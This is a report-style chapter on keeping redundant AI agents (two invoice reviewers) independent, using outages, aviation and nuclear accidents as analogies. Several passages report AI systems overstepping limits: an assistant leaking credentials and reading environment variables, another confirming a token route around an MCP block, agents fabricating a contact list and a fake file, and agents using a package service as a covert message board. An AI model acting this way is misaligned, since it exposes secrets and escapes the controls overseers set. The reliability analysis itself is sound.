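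Cloudflare was also running two versions of its traffic software, and the bad file affected both. The new version returned errors. The old one kept working but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots could also have blocked people. If two AI reviewers read the same configuration file, an error in it could similarly stop one and cause the other to keep running with wrong answers.

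Sending each new file to a few machines first would have helped here. An automated test detected the problem three minutes after the first customer errors, so even a five-minute wait might have stopped the crash from spreading. Catching the less visible fault in the old version would have required a longer wait or a direct check of the scores. Cloudflare says the file has to go out quickly because attackers keep changing their methods. The remedies it announced that day include stricter checks on its own configuration files and more global off-switches, but not a staged release of the file.

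Separate emergency access would also have helped during the Cloudflare outage. Most customers couldn't log in to Cloudflare's control panel because the login page relied on a Cloudflare product that had also failed, though those already logged in could continue. A customer that could change its settings only through that page would have had to wait.

An AI operator can't impose these procedures on its provider. On 27 February 2026, one configuration change to a safety filter that serves all of Google's Gemini models caused errors across the family for almost two hours, according to Google Cloud. An operator that used one Gemini model as the fallback for another would have had no protection from this failure, even if it changed its own prompts one at a time.

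### Instructions and enforced barriers

Some of these procedures could be instructions to the agents, such as "do not read the other reviewer's files". TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes two cases that show the limits of such instructions and of badly placed barriers.

In the first, an engineer asked a programming assistant to review proposed changes. Following the project's instructions, the assistant looked for an access token in a configuration file that also held production passwords and other credentials. It read the whole file in 10 sessions over three weeks, sending the contents to an outside AI service each time. When it found a copy of the project without the file, it retrieved all the computer's environment variables, which exposed more passwords. It then acknowledged the leak and advised replacing the credentials.

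An instruction to keep passwords private would have conflicted with the instruction to open the file. Putting the token in a separate store would have removed the conflict, because the assistant could have fetched the token without seeing anything else. As with the LiteLLM theft, a leak like this could force the invoice company to replace both reviewers' keys at once.

In the second case, a company's MCP connection blocked an assistant from accessing internal documents. An employee asked whether an API token would provide another route, and the assistant confirmed that it worked. The block applied only to the MCP connection, so anyone with a token could still reach the documents. A rule in the document system, applied to every request from the assistant or its user, would have covered both routes.

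Both cases come from NordLayer, a security vendor, which does not name the companies. They show how these failures happen but not how often.

An instruction takes almost no effort to write and can cover situations that nobody has listed. But if an agent follows it in 99% of sessions, the chance of at least one breach over 200 sessions is 87%. A working barrier does not become less reliable with use, but it covers only the routes its designer thought of, and people have a reason to bypass it if it blocks legitimate work. In Geng and Neubig's experiment, separate workspaces did better than instructions not to interfere, which also supports using barriers where they are possible. The company should use instructions for actions it can't block, and log those actions so that it can see when an agent ignores the instructions.

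Eastern had tried instructions too, rewriting the work card and posting new guidance on a bulletin board after the first three incidents. Nine more incidents followed, and neither mechanic had read the guidance. After flight 855, the airline began attaching the seals to each detector's package in a separate bag and specified at least 30 seconds for the leak check. By the time of the NTSB's report, badly fitted detectors had caused no more in-flight shutdowns at the airline.

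### What official guidance asks for

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government in August 2026, recommends more than access control. It warns that agreement between agents loses its value if they share a base model, training background or prompt. It advises organisations to vary models and prompts, have agents vote before they see each other's answers, and inject faults into tools, memory and handoffs to test whether the faults spread.

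It also says that agents should not share credentials, but its reason is accountability. An organisation could comply by using two accounts from one issuer, renewed by one script on the same night, and both accounts could still fail together.

Using different models is not enough to keep components separate, as the report's own example shows. In AI Village, a public experiment, agents running on models from several companies shared a file system. An OpenAI model invented a list of 93 contacts. A Claude model then created an empty file whose name suggested it held the list, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it, although people repeatedly told them it was not real.

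The chapter on systems that one organisation controls does not recommend staggered changes, separate pipelines or separate compute. Its guidance therefore covers independence of judgement fairly well but includes little on how to preserve independence during maintenance. The document is advisory, and it states that publication does not commit the government to any course of action. Its predecessor, the 2025 report by Reid and colleagues, recommends staged testing, which helps find links before deployment but does not control later changes. The aviation rule on dual maintenance is stricter because it limits when people may work on redundant systems. The rule was still in a copy of US regulations that CustomsMobile checked in February 2026.

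### What an assessor should ask to see

An assessor should give little weight to policies and signed checklists. Records that systems produce automatically are better evidence. The work card for flight 855 was signed for every step, including fitting seals that nobody had fitted, and one mechanic had signed for both mechanics' work. Outside inspections can also miss such failures. FAA inspectors carried out more than 500 maintenance inspections of Eastern between October 1982 and May 1983 without treating the detectors as a systemic problem.

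| Record to request | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Release log for every member, including prompts and data files | Gaps at least as long as the written wait, and different approvers |
| Each service's own log of keys | First use of the new key before deletion of the old one, and expiry dates well apart |
| Emergency-access log | A reason, a review and the reversal of temporary changes for each use |
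| Results of the last few revocation drills | Who ran them, how long access lasted after revocation, and what the other agent completed |
| Dated versions of the inventory and separation tests | A new version after each change, with failed tests as well as passes |
| List of single failures, sorted by cause | Causes that recur in different members of the group |
| List of exceptions to the waiting rule | Who approved them, and what share of all changes they make up |

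The assessor should then choose one agent and ask the staff on duty to revoke it. The assessor should be somewhat suspicious of a set of drills with no failures, because real drills usually reveal something to fix.

### Urgent patches

The strongest argument against staggering is that it leaves known faults in place. If the software around both reviewers has a security flaw, delaying B's fix gives attackers more time to exploit the flaw there. The concern is realistic, since attackers exploited the LiteLLM flaw within days of its disclosure.

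The choice depends on which risk is greater. Let f be the probability that the patch stops the reviewers, and a the daily probability that someone exploits the flaw in B. If both outcomes would do equal harm, and the wait is long enough to reveal a bad patch, then waiting w days is worthwhile as long as

a × w < f

If f is 2%, the company could wait up to 20 days when the daily risk of attack is 0.1%, about 10 hours when it is 5%, and about one hour when it is 50%. An urgent patch therefore usually calls for a shorter wait, long enough to reveal a crash but not a subtle loss of judgement.

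The two harms are rarely equal. If a bad patch stops both invoice reviewers, payments are delayed, which is inconvenient but recoverable. A fraudulent payment may be impossible to recover, which is a reason to patch both reviewers quickly. But if the two are properly separate, an attacker who takes over only B can't lift A's holds, so the company can wait longer to patch B.

The company can also avoid most of the dilemma by patching A immediately and switching B off until A has run for an hour. Attackers then can't exploit the flaw in either component, and only A depends on the untried patch. Invoices get only one review during that hour, but B can check them later. If the patch stops A from working, the company holds payments while the engineers decide whether to run B unpatched.

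The company should revoke a stolen key at once rather than follow the waiting rule, because the thief can already use it. If a thief has both reviewers' keys, the company should revoke both and accept the outage. Someone other than the engineer requesting an exception to the waiting rule should approve it. If half of all changes turn out to be urgent, the rule no longer protects the reviewers as intended.

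## How software coupling differs from coupling in an engineered plant

Many of the invoice company's methods come from nuclear power and aviation. Engineers in those fields work mostly with equipment that has a physical location, so they can often protect one pump from problems with another by putting them in separate rooms. Two nuclear accidents show which causes of failure this separation guards against and which it doesn't.

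### Fire at Browns Ferry, flood at Fukushima

On 22 March 1975, workers at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama were resealing a hole in the wall between the cable spreading room, where the plant's control cables come together, and the Unit 1 reactor building. They had opened the original seal to install more cables. According to the NRC's *Bulletin 75-04A* (1975), they filled the hole with a temporary material, which caught fire when they used a candle flame to check for draughts. Air pressure was higher on the workers' side, so the draught drew the flames through the wall. The workers fought the fire they could see, which spread only a few feet, without realising that it was also burning in the reactor building.

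According to the NRC's *Cable Tray Fire Causes Extensive Damage at Browns Ferry*, the fire began at about 12:20. Controls and instruments began behaving oddly some 20 minutes later, and the operator shut the reactor down at 12:51. Three minutes later, the plant lost electrical boards that powered cooling systems. *Response Bias of Electrical Cable Coatings at Fire Conditions* (Taylor and McGrattan, 2025) reports that the fire burned for about seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables. Unit 1 lost all its emergency core cooling equipment, and Unit 2 lost much of its own. Circuits in both redundant safety divisions failed, which was a surprise, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International.

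Operators cooled Unit 1 with equipment meant for other jobs, including a pump from the plant's normal water circuit and the pumps that serve the control rods. Neither reactor's fuel was damaged. The cable work had opened a hole in a wall that served as a barrier, much as a temporary setting can undo the separation between two agents.

A review group found serious inadequacies in fire protection at the Browns Ferry plant and made more than 50 recommendations, according to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation by the Office of Special Projects*. In the group's own report, *Recommendations Related to Browns Ferry Fire* (1976), Collins, Levine and colleagues observe that many things that seemed evident after the fire had not been evident when the plant received its permits.

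Later NRC rules require plants to keep one set of shutdown equipment free of fire damage. The owner can build a three-hour fire barrier between the two sets, leave more than 20 feet (about 6 metres) between them with nothing combustible in the gap, or enclose one set in a one-hour barrier. The second and third options also require detectors and automatic fire suppression in the area. Taylor and McGrattan add that plants which had coated their cables with fire retardant after 1975 had to count the coatings as combustible.

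*Fire When Not Ready*, an article by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US campaign group, explains that plant owners also had to consider a fire in each room in turn and show that at least one system that could cool the reactor would survive.

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan off from the power grid, and the tsunami that followed flooded its emergency power supply. Without power for cooling, fuel melted in three reactors. Around 23,000 emergency workers had taken part in the response by December 2011, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

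The plant had two separate power sources, which protects against a fault in either one. But the earthquake affected both, the first by shaking and the second by flooding. Leaving more floor space between the generators would not have helped, because water reaches the same height in every basement it can enter. One air-cooled generator at Unit 6 kept running because the flood reached neither the machine nor its switchgear. An engineer has to choose barriers for a particular cause, such as height and watertight rooms for floods, or clear space and fireproof walls for fire.

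### Two identical units on Ariane 5

Neither kind of barrier would have saved the European rocket Ariane 5, which broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight on 4 June 1996. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, Lübeck and colleagues, 1996) gives the official inquiry's account. The rocket carried two units with identical hardware and software that measured its orientation and movement. Both ran throughout the flight. The main computer used one and would switch to the other if the first failed.

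The units' software was almost the same as on the earlier Ariane 4. One part of it aligned each unit before launch and kept running for a while after lift-off, although Ariane 5 did not need it to. During the flight, this part tried to convert a value related to horizontal movement into a format too small to hold it. The specification required the processor to stop after any such error, and both units stopped because they were measuring the same flight.

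The backup unit stopped one data cycle, or 72 milliseconds, before the active unit, according to *Tema TTIT62*, a Linköping University course page that repeats the inquiry's chain of events. When the active unit stopped, the main computer had no working backup to switch to. It treated the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the nozzles as far as they would go, which turned the rocket off course.

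Stopping a unit after an error makes sense if the cause is a random hardware fault, because the other unit is probably healthy. Lions and colleagues found that the Ariane programme had a culture of addressing only random hardware failures. On this flight, the rule shut down two units whose hardware was working, and it would have shut down a third identical unit as well.

The project's engineers had looked for errors of this kind and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left the other three unprotected, partly to keep the processor's workload below 80% and partly because they believed those values could not grow too large. A ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have exposed the mistake. However, the unit's specification did not include the new rocket's trajectory, and the full flight simulations used software models in place of both units.

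The invoice reviewers could fail in a similar way if both used the same library to read PDF files. An unusual font might make the library misread a digit in a bank number, and two different models would then receive the same wrong number. Separately written libraries would lower this risk, although even independently written programs fail together more often than they would by chance.

*The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*, from the European Space Agency, advises that no sensor should stop sending its best estimate. This suits a rocket, which can't wait for a better reading. The company can delay an invoice, so it should still treat an error inside a reviewer as an unfinished review.

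### What changes with AI components

The first five rows of the table list ways AI components are harder to keep separate than plant equipment, and the last three list ways they are easier to keep separate.

| | Plant equipment | AI components |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Weakens or delays fire and some other physical causes | Gives no protection from a shared account, database or setting |
| Identical copies | Usually wear out at different times, but can share a design flaw | Can all fail on the same input at the same moment |
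| New links | Usually need a cable, a pipe or a hole in a wall | Can result from a one-line change of configuration |
| Links made during operation | Equipment does not look for new connections | Agents can find a shared service and use it to communicate |
| Hostile causes | Fire, flood and corrosion strike without regard to what is shared | An attacker can look for the shared part |
| Records | Investigators may have to recover damaged equipment | Services can log each login, request and change |
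| Cutting a link | Can take months of building work | Can take seconds, as when an administrator revokes a key |
| Testing | Often takes equipment out of service | Can run daily on a copy of the system |

In a plant, heat and water have to cross a space, and engineers can calculate how far they will get. Revoking a key that two agents share affects both at once, whether they run in the same room or on different continents. In some cloud outages, a fault in one region has stopped customers in another from signing in.

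Links between agents can also appear without the operator deciding to create them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used a package service as a message board, although nobody had set it up for that purpose. An inspector can expect the pipes in a power station to match an accurate drawing from last year, whereas an inventory of agents can be out of date within hours.

Attacks can also raise β, the fraction of a component's failures that stop its redundant counterpart too. Suppose each of two invoice reviewers depends on nine parts of its own and one that they share, and that every part is equally likely to fail by accident. One in ten of each reviewer's failures then stops the other too, so β is 0.1. An attacker who wants to stop both reviewers and knows which part they share will target that part every time. For such attacks β is in effect 1, even though the value estimated from accidents is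 0.1. Saboteurs can threaten a power station too, but they have to get inside, whereas a thief with a stolen token can attack software from anywhere.

Software failures can be easier to investigate than failures in physical equipment. After the Ariane failure, searchers had to find the rocket's two redundant units among debris scattered over about 12 square kilometres of mangrove swamp and savanna. The rocket could transmit detailed failure data only from whichever unit failed first. A login service shared by two AI reviewers can record both reviewers' failures to the second, if each reviewer has its own identity and the log is stored where the failure can't affect it.

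Separation is also easier to add in software. Browns Ferry took 18 months to recover, according to Nuclear Engineering International, and every commercial nuclear plant in the US had to change its fire protection programme. The invoice company can issue a second key in minutes, but an engineer in a hurry can put the old key back just as quickly, so the company needs repeat tests more than a power station does.

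### Digital controls in nuclear plants

Nuclear plants with digital controls fall between the two cases, because their software runs in equipment that engineers have placed in separate rooms. The main source here is the IAEA's *Protecting Against Common Cause Failures in Digital I&C Systems* (2009) (I&C means instrumentation and control). With older analogue controls, engineers assumed that common-cause failures would come from slow processes such as corrosion or wear. But a software fault can go unnoticed in every parallel copy of a control system, called a channel, until a particular event triggers it in all of them.

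According to the IAEA's guidance, such a failure requires the same fault in several components and one event that triggers it in all of them before anyone can repair the first. Except in very simple applications, nobody can show that software has no faults, so designers should also try to stop one trigger from reaching every channel. Possible triggers include 29 February, the change to summer time, and untested combinations of sensor readings. Human actions are among the most important triggers, and the guidance suggests forbidding staff to change settings in several channels at once, which the invoice company avoids by staggering its changes.

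The company could also run reviewer B a day after reviewer A. This would help against a fault that depends on the date, because A would fail before B encountered the fault, but not against a fault triggered by the invoice, since both reviewers have to read the same invoice.

Physical separation between channels does not stop every failure from spreading. The IAEA considers the spread of electrical faults along copper cables well understood, and designers can separate equipment to meet known limits. The paths of logical failures are harder to trace. One channel may wait for a message that another sends too late, or all of them may rely on one clock. Operator displays and maintenance tools need connections to every channel, and small devices such as timing relays may contain software that analysts overlook. Self-tests can also cause a joint failure by taking healthy equipment out of service,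 as AWS's health checks did in October 2025.

Some joint failures are also harder to notice than others. If a protection system starts pumps that nobody needs, operators see it at once. If it would do nothing in an emergency, they may find out only from a test or an actual emergency. Similarly, two invoice reviewers that hold every payment will draw complaints within the hour, but if both hold nothing, it may look as if the invoices have no problems.

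One defence is a backup that works differently from the main system. The IAEA warns that this adds complexity, and that operators may not know what to do when the two systems disagree. The benefit also depends on how reliable the rest of the plant is. For a rare event such as a large pipe break, hardware usually accounts for most of the risk. If the pumps and valves fail on 10 in 10,000 demands and the control software on 1, a perfect backup for the software lowers the total only from 11 to 10. The backup could also start equipment at the wrong time.

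The backup is worth more for frequent events, such as an unplanned turbine shutdown, that several different plant systems can handle. Suppose two such systems each fail on 1 occasion in 1,000, independently, so that both fail on 1 in a million. If the plant installs the same control software in both, and that software fails on 1 occasion in 10,000, disabling both, then they fail together about a hundred times more often, even though they still look like different systems.

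From 1993, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expected applicants to assume that a software fault could disable redundant digital channels together, and to show that the plant could cope, using a different backup if necessary. In May 2023, its commissioners also allowed applicants to use risk analysis to argue that they do not need an automatic backup of this kind. An applicant who makes that argument must address how likely the software is to fail, and engineers disagree about whether anyone can estimate that.

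### Whether software has a failure probability

The argument against assigning software a failure probability is that software does not fail at random. It does not wear out, a fault is either present or absent, and ordinary control software in a given state responds to a given input the same way every time. The IAEA adds that usable data are scarce, because safety systems are idle most of the time and seldom fail when needed. It also found no established relationship between how engineers develop software and how reliable it is.

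The argument for giving software a failure probability is that its inputs vary, even if the program does not. If a program fails only when two sensors disagree during a shutdown, its failure probability is the probability that they will disagree during a given shutdown. Knight and Leveson measured something similar when they tested the programs in their experiment on a million random inputs. The IAEA accepts part of this argument, since it says designers and users can influence how likely a fault is to be triggered. The practical argument is that leaving software out of a risk analysis because its failure probability is uncertain treats the software as perfect, which is surely wrong.

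As a compromise, IEC 61226, a standard that the IAEA quotes, suggests that nobody should claim a failure rate much below 1 in 10,000 demands for a system whose software meets the highest quality criteria. This limit does not come from counting failures. The Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body, has suggested that designs with good defensive features might justify a lower figure. Whatever the limit is, designers can't multiply the failure rates of two identical channels to claim a lower rate for the pair. If each channel fails on 1 demand in 10,000 and both receive the same inputs, the pair also fails on 1 in 10,000, not 1 in 100 million.

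Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets this limit takes about 30,000 demands without a failure. With one real demand a year, that would take 30,000 years. Simulated demands can be run much faster, but they have to resemble the real ones. Ariane 5 had been through many simulated flights, but none put the actual units through the new rocket's trajectory.

Operators of AI agents can collect data on failures more easily than plant operators can. A company that processes 1,000 invoices a day sees 30,000 in a month, although it has to find out which ones were wrong and start counting again when it changes a model. It also makes more sense to assign a failure probability to a language model than to a relay controller, because most language models can answer the same question differently on different runs.

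Using a probability is justified only while the mix of inputs stays roughly the same. This probably holds for suppliers' honest mistakes, but it does not hold for fraud, because a fraudster who finds wording that both reviewers accept can use it on every invoice from then on. The company can therefore reasonably keep its calculated miss rates for honest mistakes. For fraud, it should check whether any single document, account or record could defeat both reviewers, and remove each one it finds.

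### Plant methods that carry over

| Plant method | Does it carry over? | What the operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for coupling factors | Yes | A list that covers accounts, settings and suppliers as well as places |
| Modelling shared equipment explicitly | Yes | A failure rate for each shared service |
| Assuming the loss of each room in turn | Yes, with shared services in place of rooms | An up-to-date inventory |
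| Staggered testing | Yes | Different test days for different members of the group |
| Separation by distance | Only for physical causes | The locations of the data centres |
| β from generic tables | Not without new evidence | Records of single and joint failures among similar agents |
| The limit of 1 failure in 10,000 demands | Not without new evidence | Test results for the agents themselves |

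The NRC's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* warns against ending the search for coupling factors too soon. After one component fails, plant owners often try to show that its partner is unaffected by testing the partner or pointing to small differences between their parts. The NRC accepts neither as proof, because the cause may lie in how the organisation works. Suppose reviewer A's key expires because nobody at the invoice company records expiry dates. Reviewer B has a different key that works today, but nobody recorded its expiry date either, so A's failure should still count as a warning about B.

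This rule may be too strict for software. An engineer can often replay the input that broke A to see what B does, but nobody can put a second pump through the same ten years of wear. If B handles the input correctly, the company has good evidence that B does not share that fault, but no evidence about other faults from the same source. The NRC concedes that its methods can overestimate or underestimate the risk.

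The invoice company's estimates already model shared equipment explicitly, with a separate term for the supplier-record server. Staggered testing, or testing redundant components at different times, would be new to the company. Suppose the company tests each reviewer every 30 days, and a silent fault appears in both between tests. If it tests both on the same day, the fault stays hidden for 15 days on average and 30 at most. If it tests them 15 days apart, the average falls to 7.5 days and the maximum to 15, with no extra tests. This works only if staff check the second reviewer as soon as the first fails its test. Staggering the tests also means that a badly run test can damage only one reviewer at a time.

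A generic β can be too high or too low for software. The values in tables come from hardware, where a shared cause often gives some warning and may leave a component working. Two copies of one deterministic program that always receive the same inputs share every fault in it, so their β for software faults is close to 1. Two agents with different models, suppliers and data could have a much lower β, but nobody has counted enough failures to say how much lower. A checklist that gives credit for separate rooms would also lower the estimated β for two reviewers that still log in with the same key.

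Physical distance still matters for the machines that run the software. The IAEA lists power and air conditioning among the systems that otherwise separate equipment may share, and data centres depend on both. Two agents with separate identities, models and data will still stop together if their processors are in one building and its cooling fails. The plant engineer's questions apply to this hardware unchanged. The invoice company should ask each model provider which sites serve its requests, whether those sites share a power supply, and how far their generators and switchgear are above the highest likely flood.
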